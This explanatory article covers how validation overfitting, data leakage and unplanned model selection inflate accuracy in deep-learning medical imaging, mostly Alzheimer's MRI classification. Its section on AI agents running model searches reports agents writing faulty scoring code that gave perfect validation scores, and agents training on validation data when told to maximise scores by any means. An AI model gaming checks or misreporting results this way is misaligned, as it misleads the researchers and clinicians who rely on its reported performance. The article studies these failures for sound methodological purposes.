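# Held-out test sets in deep-learning medical imaging: validation overfitting, data leakage and unplanned model selection

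## What are training, validation and test sets, and what is each for?

In medical imaging, deep learning means fitting a neural network, a mathematical function with up to many millions of adjustable numbers, to scans that doctors have already diagnosed. With that many numbers to adjust, a network can match the diagnoses for those scans almost perfectly and still do badly on new patients. Researchers therefore keep some scans out of the fitting, as a held-out test set, and judge the finished network on them. They use its accuracy on this set to estimate how often it will be right about new patients.

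The substitution works only if the test scans had no influence on the network. They can easily influence it through repeated tuning, through a patient whose scans are in both the training and test sets, or through an earlier round of training on scans that had not yet been divided into sets. Much of the evidence on how serious this is comes from brain MRI.

For example, a network can use a structural MRI scan, a picture of brain anatomy made with magnets and radio waves, to classify a person as having Alzheimer's disease (AD) or being cognitively normal (CN). The scan contains relevant information because the disease destroys tissue throughout the brain. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019) reviewed 32 studies that built networks to recognise stages of the disease from such scans. Of these, 25 tried to distinguish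 AD from CN, although the reviewers admit that this task has limited clinical relevance.

### People, sessions, scans and slices

The data come in nested units. A subject is one person in a study. Each subject comes in for several visits, called sessions, often months or years apart. A session yields a 3D scan made up of small cubes called voxels, each with its own brightness. A slice is a two-dimensional image of one layer of the scan.

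Wen and colleagues used image volumes of 169 by 208 by 179 voxels, with each voxel measuring one millimetre per side. Slicing a volume from ear to ear gives 169 slices. They discarded the outermost 20 at each end, which contain little useful information, and kept the remaining 129.

Their AD and CN groups held 666 people, 336 with the disease and 330 without. These people had 2,936 sessions in total, with the healthy ones averaging five or six each. At 129 slices a session, that makes 378,744 slices. A paper could accurately report that a network trained on single slices has close to 380,000 images to learn from, but those images show only 666 brains. Two slices a millimetre apart in one head are nearly identical, and two scans of one person a year apart are also similar. For learning what Alzheimer's disease looks like across people, the dataset is much closer in size to 666 than to 380,000.

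Raw archives can hold many image records per person. For *Conditional Latent Diffusion for Synthetic Brain MRI in Alzheimer's Disease* (2026), one query returned 13,988 records from 603 people, about 23 each, because the archive holds scans from multiple visits, different types of scan and several processed versions of the same scan.

### The cohorts and the diagnoses

Three public collections supply most of the scans. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) began in 2003 as a public-private partnership. ADNI reports that its first phase included 400 people with mild cognitive impairment, 200 with early AD and 200 elderly controls. The current phase involves more than 60 research centres in the United States and Canada and will enrol up to 1,500 people. Some volunteers take part in more than one phase, so adding the phase totals would count them more than once. *MEMOIR-VLM*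 (2026), which needed a diagnosis and one anatomical scan per person, used 2,363 people from ADNI.

The Australian Imaging, Biomarkers and Lifestyle study (AIBL) has similar entry criteria, and Wen and colleagues could use 598 of its participants. They also took 193 participants, all aged 62 or over, from the Open Access Series of Imaging Studies (OASIS).

People with mild cognitive impairment (MCI) have measurable deficits that are not severe enough to count as dementia. Some of them go on to develop AD and others do not, and doctors would like to know who will. Wen and colleagues call MCI progressive (pMCI) if the diagnosis changed to AD within 36 months of a given visit, and stable (sMCI) if it did not. People whom the study did not follow for long enough belong to neither group.

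The labels differ slightly in meaning between datasets. In ADNI and AIBL, a physician makes the diagnosis after a series of clinical tests. In OASIS, the diagnosis is based on a single dementia rating scale, and all people who score above zero are labelled AD, including some who would be labelled MCI in ADNI.

### Weights, hyperparameters and the three sets

Training automatically adjusts a network's weights, the numbers it uses to turn a scan into a probability of AD. A formula called the loss measures how far that probability is from the true diagnosis, and an algorithm changes each weight slightly to reduce the loss. One pass through all the training scans is an epoch. Wen and colleagues trained their whole-brain network for up to 50 epochs. One of its layers connects 32,256 inputs to 1,300 outputs, so that layer alone has nearly 42 million weights, and training has to set them all using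 scans from a few hundred people.

Researchers must choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. These include how far the weights move at each step (the learning rate), how many layers the network has, and what share of its units to switch off at random during training (the dropout rate). The training scans are a poor guide to these choices, because a bigger network that trains for longer will nearly always fit them better, until it has memorised them. A researcher who went by training accuracy would therefore keep picking the biggest network and the longest run.

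The researcher therefore trains several versions of the network on the training set, runs each on a second group of scans, the validation set, and keeps the one that does best there. This is model selection. Early stopping is a common form of it, though it hardly feels like a choice. Software scores the network on the validation set as training proceeds. Training stops once the validation loss has stayed above its lowest value for a fixed number of epochs (Wen and colleagues allowed between 5 and 20), and the software keeps the weights from the epoch with the best validation score. A single run of 50 epochs can thus compare 50 candidate networks on the same validation scans.

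By this point the validation set has influenced the network, though less directly than the training set, so it can no longer give an unbiased score. The third group, the test set, is used to provide one. *Data Set Terminology of Deep Learning in Medicine* (Walston, Seki and colleagues, 2024) takes its definitions from the statistician Brian Ripley, who in 1996 reserved the test set "only to assess the performance of a fully-specified classifier". A classifier is fully specified when its weights, its hyperparameters, its stopping point and the cut-off above which a probability counts as AD are all final.

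In practice, the training set gets the largest share of the data. *Alzheimer’s disease detection from structural brain MRI using FFA U-Net segmentation* (2026) used one scan per person from ADNI and put 506 people in the training set, 168 in the validation set and 169 in the test set.

These sets are internal because they all come from one pool. An external test set comes from a different study or hospital, as when researchers train a network on ADNI and test it on AIBL. Walston and colleagues consider external testing necessary because a network may have learned a shortcut that exists only in the collection it was trained on, and an internal test set would contain the same shortcut.

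European law defines the three sets in much the same way. The AI Act, in the European Commission's text of *Article 3*, defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters" and validation data as data for tuning its "non-learnable parameters" and its learning process. Testing data are used to evaluate the system independently before it goes on the market.

The word "validation" has different meanings in medicine and engineering. In medicine, validating a diagnostic tool means checking the finished product, which engineers call testing. Walston and colleagues give the example of a well-known 2016 study of diabetic eye disease in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, where "tuning set" means the engineer's validation set and "validation set" means the test set. A reader who confuses the terms will mistake a tuning score for a final result, or the reverse.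 In the reporting guideline *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024) discourage the word and suggest "tuning" or "model optimization" instead.

### Cross-validation

Giving 168 people to the validation set takes a fifth of the data away from training, and the verdict still depends on which 168 they happen to be. Cross-validation spreads the luck around. In k-fold cross-validation the researcher divides the people into k groups of roughly equal size, called folds, trains a network on all the folds but one, and scores it on the fold left out. After k rounds every fold has had its turn, and the overall score is the average:

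CV score = (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_k) / k

Here A_j is the accuracy on fold j of a network trained on the other folds. Five is a common choice for k. The largest possible k is the number of people, in which case each network is evaluated on a single person (leave-one-out cross-validation).

Papers use cross-validation for two different purposes, and readers can't tell which from the name alone. *3D MRI-Based Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Multi-Modal 3D CNN* (2026) divides 235 people into five folds of about 47 and uses each fold in turn as the test set. The validation scans come from a tenth of the people in the other four folds. Each person is tested exactly once, but each fold is tested on a different network, so the average result describes the method of building networks more than any one network.

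*Predicting categorical and continuous Alzheimer's disease outcomes from a single MRI scan* (2026) keeps 195 of its 1,950 ADNI participants out of training and validation as a test set. The researchers run nine-fold cross-validation on the other 1,755 and use the scores to choose between models, so the folds are validation sets and the cross-validation score is a tuning score. Nested cross-validation uses an inner loop for tuning and an outer loop for testing.

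### Balanced accuracy

Plain accuracy, the share of people the network classifies correctly, is misleading when one group is much larger than the other. Wen and colleagues' AIBL data included 429 CN participants and 76 with AD. A program that ignored the scans and always answered "normal" would have an accuracy of 0.85 (429 out of 505) but miss all 76 patients.

Balanced accuracy works out the accuracy within each class first and then averages:

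Balanced accuracy = ½ × (correct AD / all AD + correct CN / all CN)

The first fraction is the sensitivity and the second is the specificity. For the program that always answers "normal", they are 0 and 1, so its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as tossing a coin. A network that found 60 of the 76 patients and correctly labelled 386 of the 429 healthy people as normal would have a plain accuracy of 0.88 and a balanced accuracy of about 0.84. Its balanced accuracy is lower because it did worse on the patients, who are the smaller group.

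### Three ways to get a misleading score

*Validation overfitting* means choosing a model partly because it suits the chance features of the validation set, so that its validation score overstates its accuracy on new patients. Suppose a researcher compares two versions of the AD network on 80 validation patients. Over thousands of new patients, each version would be right 83% of the time. On these 80, version A gets 65 right and version B gets 68, because B happened to get three more borderline cases right. The researcher keeps B and records its accuracy as 0.85. The researcher has done nothing improper, but that figure is too high. An untouched test set would still give a fair estimate of B's accuracy.

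*Data leakage* is any use of test data, or of data tied to test subjects, in building the model. For example, researchers might scan a woman with Alzheimer's disease at four visits, then split all the study's scans at random, putting three of hers in the training set and the fourth in the test set. The shape of her skull and the folds of her brain barely change between visits, so the network can classify the fourth scan correctly by its resemblance to the other three, even if the network has learned nothing about the disease. The test score is then wrong, even if the researchers trained only one network and tuned nothing.

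*Unplanned model selection* happens when test results influence the choice of model, although nobody intended them to. For example, a careful team keeps each person's scans in the same set and tunes only on the validation set. The final network scores 0.78 on the test set, which is lower than the team had hoped. They review their work, decide that the scans needed tighter cropping, retrain, and get 0.82, which they report in the paper. Each step was reasonable, and no test scan was used in training. But the team would not have changed the cropping if the first score had been 0.84, so they used the test set to choose between networks, which should be done with the validation set.

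Some authors call all of this leakage. Wen and colleagues define leakage as the use of test data in any part of the training process. One cause they list is the lack of an independent test set, where hyperparameters are tuned on the test scans. They also count choosing a network's design through repeated test evaluations as leakage, but they left it out of their survey because most papers do not describe that step. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) grades studies by their risk of leakage. Its high-risk class includes studies that split one person's slices across sets and studies with no hold-out or validation set.

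The broad usage makes some sense, because in every case scans meant for testing the network also influenced its development. But the problems need different fixes. Splitting the data by patient instead of by image, as Tejani and colleagues recommend, keeps the scans from the woman's four visits in the same set, but it doesn't address the cropping example.

### Why medical imaging is so exposed

These failures can occur anywhere in machine learning, but in medical imaging the harm from an inflated score is unusually easy to see. Young and colleagues point to the new Alzheimer's drugs lecanemab and donanemab, which cause abnormalities visible on brain scans in 10 to 40% of patients. Some of these abnormalities are dangerous, and a network with an inflated score could help to put the wrong person on such a drug.

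The data also make these failures more likely. According to Wen and colleagues, a typical Alzheimer's imaging dataset has a few hundred samples, compared with several million in ordinary computer vision. In a fold of 47 people, one lucky guess changes the accuracy by about two percentage points. Studies like ADNI also follow people over time, so their archives contain repeated images of the same person. Randomly shuffling the images will almost certainly put at least one person's images in more than one set.

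Researchers can also try many configurations of a network. Five hyperparameters with four possible values each give 1,024 combinations, and the cropping, the choice of slices and the overall design can vary too. Wen and colleagues suspect that many of the teams in their survey tried numerous combinations and reported only the one they kept.

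## Why does repeated tuning inflate accuracy on the validation set?

Suppose a network would classify 80% of all future patients correctly. On 100 validation patients it will rarely score exactly 0.80. If those 100 happen to include a few more easy cases than usual, it might score 0.84, and with a few more hard ones it might score 0.77. In other words:

validation accuracy = true accuracy + sampling error

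For a single network that the researcher picked in advance, the sampling error averages to zero over many possible groups of patients, so the score is an unbiased estimate of the network's true accuracy. When the researcher tests several networks and keeps the one with the highest score, the estimate is no longer unbiased. Each score is the sum of true accuracy and sampling error, so picking the highest score tends to favor a positive error as well as high accuracy. The chosen network's score therefore tends to overstate its true accuracy.

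### The best of k scores

If a network has probability p of being right about each of n patients, the typical size of its sampling error is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.80 and n = 100, the standard error is √(0.16 / 100) = 0.04, so the score will lie between 0.76 and 0.84 about two-thirds of the time.

Now take two networks, both with a true accuracy of 0.80, and assume for the moment that their sampling errors are independent. Each of them scores 0.80 on average, but the higher of the two scores averages about 0.82. For k such networks the formula is:

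expected best score = p + c_k × standard error

Here c_k is the average of the highest of k random draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000. The best of 10 networks therefore scores about 0.86 on average, the best of 50 about 0.89, and the best of 1,000 about 0.93. The bell curve slightly overestimates the highest scores, and an exact calculation gives 0.92 for 1,000 networks. All these networks are equally good, so the one with the highest score will still classify only about 80% of new patients correctly.

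The excess grows slowly with k. The first 10 networks add six percentage points, and the next 990 add only seven more, so trying 10 versions instead of 1,000 avoids about half the excess. Adding patients also reduces the excess slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of n. With the 168 validation patients of one Alzheimer's study described earlier, the standard error would be 0.031, and the best of 50 equally accurate networks would score about 0.87.

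Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, give a version of the argument that doesn't assume the scores follow a bell curve. If each score is equally likely to fall above or below the true accuracy, the chance that all k scores fall below it is (1/2)^k. The chance that the best score is above the true accuracy is then 1 − (1/2)^k, which is 99.9% for 10 models.

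### Models tested on the same patients

The assumption of independent errors is too pessimistic for a real search, because all the candidates are scored on the same patients. Some patients are difficult for any network to classify, because the disease may be at an early stage and the brain still look normal, or the doctor's diagnosis may be wrong. If the validation set contains many such patients, every candidate scores lower. The candidates also usually share their training scans and most of their design, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

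Let r be the correlation between the sampling errors of any two candidates. Each candidate's error then has two parts:

error of model i = standard error × (√r × S + √(1 − r) × E_i)

S is the luck that all the models share, and E_i is the luck of model i alone. Shared luck raises or lowers every score by the same amount, so it has no effect on which model wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the private luck can influence the choice, so the excess shrinks by the factor √(1 − r):

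expected best score = p + √(1 − r) × c_k × standard error

With r = 0.75 the factor is 0.5, and the excess is half as large.

| Number of equal models (k) | Expected best score, independent errors | Expected best score, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 0.862 | 0.831 |
| 50 | 0.890 | 0.845 |
| 1,000 | 0.930 | 0.865 |

The correlation r between two networks' errors affects how often exactly one of them is right. If both have a true accuracy of 0.80 and their errors are independent, this happens on 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 32% of patients. With a correlation of r, the share falls to 32% × (1 − r), which is 8% when r is 0.75. Two networks can therefore be right or wrong together on 92 patients out of 100, and the differences on the other eight are still enough for chance to raise the measured accuracy of the best of 50 networks by 4.5 points. Researchers can estimate r for their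 own candidates by counting the patients on whom only one of two networks was right.

### When some candidates really are better

Searching is only useful if the candidate models differ in quality, so suppose their true accuracies vary around 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.03. Suppose also that the sampling errors are independent, with a standard error of 0.04. The validation scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and the highest of 50 scores averages 0.80 + 2.25 × 0.05, or about 0.91.

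On average, only 36% of that 11-point lead is real. This share is the variance in true accuracy divided by the variance in scores (0.03² / 0.05²). The winner's true accuracy is therefore about 0.84 on average, and its score is seven points too high, compared with nine when all the networks were equal. The search was still worth running, since a network picked at random would average 0.80. But the winner is usually not the most accurate of the 50, whose true accuracy would be about 0.87 on average.

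Repeated tuning inflates validation accuracy most when the candidate models are about equally accurate, because luck then has the most influence on which one scores highest. This is usual late in a project, when the obvious improvements are in place and the researcher is choosing between small variations. If one candidate is truly 15 points better than the rest, it will score highest on almost any set of patients, so luck barely affects the choice and the winning score is nearly unbiased.

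### Choices that count as selection

The k in these formulas includes every version the researcher would have kept if it had scored best, which is usually far more than the number of networks described in the paper.

Early stopping adds one candidate for every epoch. Neighbouring epochs give very similar networks, so r is close to 1 and the inflation from one run is small, but it adds to the inflation from every other choice. *Predicting recovery following stroke* (2024) handles this by dividing patients into five balanced groups. The researchers used four groups for training and validation, and used the validation results to decide when to stop training. They then measured final accuracy on the fifth group, which had no part in any of these decisions.

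Preprocessing choices can also be tuned to the validation set. A researcher may compare two ways of cropping the scans or evening out their brightness, or try excluding blurred scans, and keep whichever option gives the better validation score. Training the same network from different random starting weights and keeping the best run is also selection, although the method has not changed.

Manual adjustment, where the researcher looks at the score, changes something and tries again, is the hardest kind of repeated tuning to detect. A 2022 review, *Machine learning for medical imaging*, calls this "overfitting by observer". In *I tried a bunch of things*, Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020) informally surveyed studies that classify brain data and rarely found any documented precaution against it. They contrast it with double-dipping, in which researchers pick the most active parts of a brain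 scan and then run their statistics on those same parts. A careful reader can usually spot double-dipping in the methods section, but can't tell how many versions a team tried and dropped.

Cross-validation doesn't prevent this inflation. If a researcher computes a cross-validation score for each of 40 settings and reports the highest, that score is the best of 40 noisy averages, and the chosen settings may suit this particular group of people. The noise is smaller than in a single fold because everyone in the dataset contributes to the score. For 235 people and a true accuracy of 0.80, the standard error would be roughly 0.026, compared with 0.058 for one fold of 47.

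Statisticians have long known about this. According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, Stone, one of the inventors of cross-validation, was the first to distinguish between using it to choose a model and using it to assess one.

### High scores from data with nothing to find

A good way to measure the inflation is to run a search on data with no signal. On such data, every classifier is right half the time on new cases, so any better score must come from selection.

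Varma and Simon studied this inflation with artificial gene-expression data, which resemble medical images in having few samples and many measurements per sample. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples split equally between two classes and 6,000 random numbers per sample. On each dataset they tuned two kinds of classifier. The first assigns a sample to the class with the more similar average profile. Its one setting controls how many genes it uses, and they chose the value with the lowest error in ten-fold cross-validation. The second was a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between the classes. They tuned its two settings by leave-one-out cross-validation. They then tested each tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples.

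On the new samples, both classifiers were wrong 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Their cross-validation errors averaged 37.8% and 41.7%, so tuning a single setting had made one of them look 62% accurate when it did no better than chance. In more than a fifth of the datasets, the cross-validation error was over 20 points too low. These figures roughly match the best-of-k formula. With 40 samples, the standard error is about eight points, so choosing the best of 10 independent scores would produce a bias of roughly 12 points.

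Varma and Simon also showed that nested cross-validation removes nearly all of this bias.

Hosseini and colleagues used real electroencephalograms (EEG), recordings of the brain's electrical activity from 32 electrodes on the scalp, so that the noise would be realistic. The 24 volunteers had watched a rapid stream of letters and reported the one or two digits hidden in it. The classifiers had to tell from the EEG whether a trial had contained one digit or two, but the researchers had first shuffled the labels at random, so the EEG held no information about them.

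In their first experiment, they put 12 volunteers in a tuning set and 12 in an untouched test set, which they call a lock box. They tried 40 configurations on the tuning set (four types of classifier with ten settings each) and scored them by AUC, using five-fold cross-validation. The AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random case from one class above a random case from the other, with 0.5 being chance. They repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times with new shuffles.

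Hosseini and colleagues found that the winning configuration had a mean AUC of 0.516 on the tuning set and 0.500 in the lock box. An excess of 0.016 is too small to be useful for diagnosis, but researchers in this branch of neuroscience often want to know whether a brain signal carries any information at all, so a small but statistically significant excess can be mistaken for a discovery. The score was also an average over many pairs of moments in the recording and over 12 people, so it varied less by chance than a single accuracy would have, which left less room for selection to inflate it.

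The simplest configurations ranked both first and last most often, even though people often expect complex classifiers to be the ones that overfit. The simplest configurations' scores varied more from one shuffle to the next, and when there is no real difference between candidates, those with the most variable scores are the most likely to rank first or last.

The second experiment was closer to a long tuning process. The researchers gave an SVM 64 numbers per trial, each describing the strength of the EEG signal at one frequency, and used a search program to adjust the weight of each frequency. In every round, the program tried ten sets of weights, scored each on ten random divisions of the tuning data, kept the best set and made ten slightly altered copies of it. After 400 rounds, it had tried 4,000 sets of weights. The researchers ran this search 16 times, each with a new lock box containing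 15% of the data.

All 16 searches ended with a statistically significant result on the tuning data. In the lock boxes, one of the 16 results was significant, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. The significance test did not account for the search because it was run afterwards. It compared the tuned classifier with classifiers trained on newly shuffled labels using the same final weights, even though 400 rounds of tuning had fitted those weights to the original labels.

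### When tuning makes the model worse

In these experiments all the candidates were equally useless, so tuning could distort the score but not damage the model. When the data contain a real pattern to learn, tuning can also make the model worse. Cawley and Talbot (2010) demonstrated this in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, using an artificial problem for which they could generate unlimited test data. They drew 1,000 samples of 64 cases each and, for every sample, adjusted a classifier's settings step by step to reduce its error in four-fold cross-validation. The cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning. The average error on new data fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the later adjustments suited only the peculiarities of the 64 cases in each sample.

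They then compared a simple and a flexible version of the same classifier on 13 standard datasets. The simple version has one scale setting for all the measurements, and the flexible version has a separate one for each. The flexible version did worse on most of the datasets, even though it can always reproduce the simple one and so would never do worse with perfect tuning. On a heart disease dataset with 170 training cases and 13 measurements, the flexible version had the lower cross-validation loss during tuning (37.0 compared with 42.6), so anyone choosing by that score would have picked it. But its error on the test data was higher (22.8% compared with 16.7%).

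In their last experiment, Cawley and Talbot tested the common practice of tuning the settings on all the data in a "preliminary study", then fixing them for cross-validation. This means the settings have already been adjusted to suit the data in every test fold. Compared with tuning afresh inside each fold, the practice gave a lower error estimate on all 13 datasets, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant on 11 of them.

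Most of these biases are below half a point, far smaller than in the best-of-k example. The classifier had only two settings, and neighbouring values of a setting give similar predictions, so r was probably high. But small biases matter when the differences between methods are small. The bias was largest on the breast cancer data, at 1.19 points. Three competing classifiers that Cawley and Talbot tested fairly on those data differed by only about 0.2 points.

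Even if every team's scores are inflated, comparisons between methods can be unfair because some methods gain more than others. Cawley and Talbot tested this using another popular shortcut, in which researchers tune on the first five of 100 divisions of the data and reuse the median settings for all of them. On the heart disease data, this reduced one classifier's error by 1.0 point and another's by only 0.3. The shortcut significantly favoured the same classifier on five of the 13 datasets. They also found that it inflates accuracy most when the selection method is noisy, and therefore unreliable.

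How often does tuning go this badly wrong? In the largest recent study, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed stored searches from seven earlier projects. They distinguish the gap between validation and test error, which they consider normal and often harmless, from what they call overtuning:

overtuning = test error of the model now chosen − lowest test error of any model chosen so far

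Overtuning is above zero when the search ends with a worse model than one it had selected earlier, because the later model had a better validation score. Schneider and colleagues divide overtuning by the search's largest improvement over its first model, so a value of 1 means that the whole improvement was lost. About 60% of searches had no overtuning. In about 30%, more than a tenth of the improvement was lost, and in about 10% the final model was worse than the first. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches that never improved on their first model by more than 0.001.

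Most searches therefore don't harm the model, even when they inflate its validation score. The danger is greater with small datasets. Schneider and colleagues cite Fabris and Freitas, who studied 17 datasets and found that the gap between validation and test scores was common in those with 1,000 observations or fewer. Most brain-imaging datasets are that small if each person counts as one observation.

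Sometimes a search leaves no visible inflation. *A preregistered, open pipeline for early cerebral palsy risk assessment* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.77 on 186 infants who were set aside before any tuning and looked at only after every feature, processing step and algorithm had been publicly registered. That AUC is close to the cross-validation score, which is encouraging. But only 19 of the infants were in the at-risk group, so its standard error is about 0.06, and the cross-validation score could have been inflated by several hundredths without this comparison revealing it.

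### When AI agents run the search

Programs have searched lists of settings for decades. Newer systems use AI agents that write the training code, run it, read the validation score and decide what to try next, often repeating this cycle for days. These agents can try far more versions than a person would, and several teams have measured how this affects the gap between validation and hidden test scores.

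The largest effects come from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions that ranks entrants on hidden test sets. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment with agents on these competitions. Choosing the agents' final entries by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of attempts that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That probably overstates the loss, because choosing by test score also favours entries that did well on the test set partly by chance.

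Hambardzumyan and colleagues then ran their own agents on 30 competitions. In one condition, the agents chose their own validation splits and reported their own scores. After 24 hours they ranked above 57% of the human entrants on average, and they made no further progress by 72 hours. In the other condition, a separate program scored every version on the same fixed data, whose labels the agents could not see. These agents ranked above 72% of the entrants after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours. The results changed little when the researchers chose the final entry using a fresh set of data instead of the data that had guided the search.

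The researchers conclude that the problem comes from noise, such as lucky splits, and not from agents memorising the validation data. As the term is used here, validation overfitting includes keeping a model because of a lucky split. The formula with r also suggests why a fixed split might help. If every version has its own validation split, the versions share less of their luck, so r is low and there is more luck specific to each version for selection to act on. The experiment can't show whether fixing the split helped, because the second condition also hid the labels and took the scoring away from the agents. The scoring change mattered because some agents had written faulty scoring code that produced perfect validation scores. Schneider and colleagues also describe contrary evidence from two studies of ordinary hyperparameter searches, in which drawing a new split for each configuration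 led to better models.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found much less inflation. Their agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, worked on eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling. Validation scores stayed close to scores on hidden data, even over several hundred attempts on some tasks. In a second version of the experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the previous best. The gap between validation and hidden-data scores was then 0.0 to 1.9 percentage points on the five classification tasks.

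The researchers' explanation is that good solutions are simple to describe. They had another model summarise each winning strategy in 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and gave the summary to a new agent that had no access to the validation set. In 38 of 41 cases the new agent came within 5% of the original result or beat it. A description that short has little room for details about particular validation examples. The agents could still overfit when the researchers gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. They often trained on those examples, and in 38 of 102 checkpoints the validation score was more than 10% better than the hidden score.

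These results don't apply directly to brain scans, because the smallest validation sets in the study by Bertran and colleagues had 5,000 examples. Suppose an agent tries 300 equally good versions of a network with a true accuracy of 0.80, and r is 0.75. The best score would be about 0.8 percentage points too high with 5,000 validation examples, and about 4.4 percentage points too high with 168 patients.

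Agents have also attempted medical tasks, but the published results are mainly about how well their models perform. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) gave agents 20 medical imaging challenges, including outlining stroke damage on brain MRI. On that task, the agents' outlines scored at most 0.04 for overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.79 for human competitors. Inflated validation scores matter less when the imaging models are this poor, but the agents relied on language models from 2025, and newer ones are much stronger.

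Agents already do better with tables of patient data. In *Auto-MD-bench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 15 clinical prediction tasks with the test labels hidden. The two best agents each beat a simple standard model on 14 of the 15 tasks, so their tuning had produced real improvements. But their risk estimates were about three times as far from the true frequencies as those of the standard models. The researchers had asked the agents only to rank patients well by risk. When they also asked for accurate risk estimates on one diabetes dataset, the average error of those estimates fell from 0.172 to 0.016, and the ranking was about as good as before.

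## Why should the test set be fixed and concealed before the model search?

Tuning inflates the validation score because researchers use the same patients' data to choose the model and then to evaluate it. A test set avoids this bias only if it plays no part in the choice. Researchers rarely plan to select a model on its test score, but they often see test scores while they can still change the model, and it is then hard not to adjust it in response.

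### When a test score is unbiased

As the previous section explained, a network picked in advance gets an unbiased score on a random group of patients. A test score is therefore unbiased if the researchers finish the network before they see the score. If they keep the network partly because of its test score, the test patients are no longer a random group for judging it, because the network is more likely to happen to do well on them than on other patients.

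Even a mild reaction to test scores can measurably inflate the reported accuracy. Suppose a team has 100 test patients and keeps revising its network until its test accuracy reaches 0.80. Suppose also that the revisions leave the true accuracy at 0.80 and that the versions' sampling errors are independent. About half of the versions will reach the target by chance, so the team needs only about two on average. The score it reports averages 0.83 because it discards every score below 0.80. The bias would be smaller if the versions made similar mistakes.

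Every part that affects the model's predictions has to be final before testing, including parts that are easy to overlook. Some of the methods that Wen and colleagues compared classify a brain scan piece by piece and combine the results in a vote that gives more weight to the more accurate pieces. They calculated these weights on the validation set and kept them unchanged for the test set. Recalculating the weights on the test set would have let the test diagnoses influence the classifier.

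### Fixing the list and hiding the scores

Fixing a test set and concealing it each prevent errors that the other does not. Fixing it means deciding which people are in it and keeping to that list. Concealing it means keeping its results, and preferably its scans and diagnoses, from the people who build the model until the model is final.

If the list of test patients isn't fixed, a team can improve its score by changing the patients instead of the network. It might split the data at random and score 0.77, then split them again with a different seed and score 0.84. If the team reports the second figure, it has selected test patients who happened to give a higher score.

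Excluding scans can have the same effect. A researcher looks through the scans that the network got wrong, notices that some are blurred, and removes them. The blurred scans that the network got right stay in, because nobody had a reason to check them. If the network was right about 80 of 100 patients and the researcher removes five of the 20 errors, the accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.84. Wen and colleagues avoided this by using an exclusion rule that did not depend on the diagnosis. A separate program estimated the probability that each scan was properly aligned with a standard brain. They discarded scans below 0.5 and inspected the remaining ones below 0.70 by eye, and excluded 30 ADNI scans as a result.

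The list of test patients also has to be drawn up before development begins. If a team develops its method on a whole collection for six months and only then draws 200 people for testing, their images have already influenced the cropping, the choice of slices and the model design.

However, a fixed list does not stop a team from looking at the results. The team may leave the 200 test patients out of training yet still run each new version of the model on them out of curiosity. Concealment is meant to prevent this. At its weakest, it is a promise not to run the test. A stronger arrangement is for a colleague who isn't building the model to hold the diagnoses, accept one set of predictions and return one score. The colleague still needs a fixed list, because if each request brought a new random group of patients, the team could keep whichever score was highest.

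### Forms of unplanned model selection

Small choices can have much the same effect as training 50 networks, testing them all and reporting the luckiest, which few researchers would knowingly do. For example, a training program may plot test accuracy after every epoch, and the paper may report the highest point on the curve. Or a team may train one design from five random starting points, get test scores between 0.78 and 0.83, and describe the 0.83 network as its model.

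In cross-validation, the equivalent is to report the best fold, which can be misleading. One version of Wen and colleagues' whole-brain network had validation balanced accuracies of 0.74, 0.77, 0.83, 0.83 and 0.90 on its five folds, an average of 0.82. When they ran the same five networks on one common test set, balanced accuracy ranged only from 0.79 to 0.85, and the network that had scored 0.90 scored 0.85. Most of the spread between folds therefore came from the people in each fold. A study that used these folds for testing and reported only the best one would have given 0.90 for a method that averages 0.82.

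Redesigning a network after a disappointing test, as in the earlier cropping example, is harder to recognize as selection because it feels like ordinary problem-solving. A team might add a layer after a poor score and then report only the final network and its test score, so readers cannot tell that the test set influenced the design.

The team can also leave the network alone and change how it measures success. If the balanced accuracy is 0.76 and the AUC is 0.84, the team might put the AUC in the abstract because it looks better. Or it might move the cut-off for classifying a scan as AD from 0.50 to 0.43 because more of the test patients are then classified correctly. Wen and colleagues calculated five measures for every model, but they used balanced accuracy throughout the paper and published the other four online.

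Chance affects subgroup results even more because subgroups are small. Suppose a network classifies 80% of patients correctly at every age, and a team divides 100 test patients into four age groups of 25. The standard error in each group is 8 percentage points, and the best group's accuracy will be about 88% on average. The team may then report that the network works particularly well for that age group.

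A team can favour its own method by putting less effort into tuning the baseline, the older or simpler method it uses for comparison. Suppose it tries 50 versions of its new network on 100 test patients and runs the baseline once with default settings. If every model has a true accuracy of 0.80 and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.75, the best-scoring version will appear to beat the baseline by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

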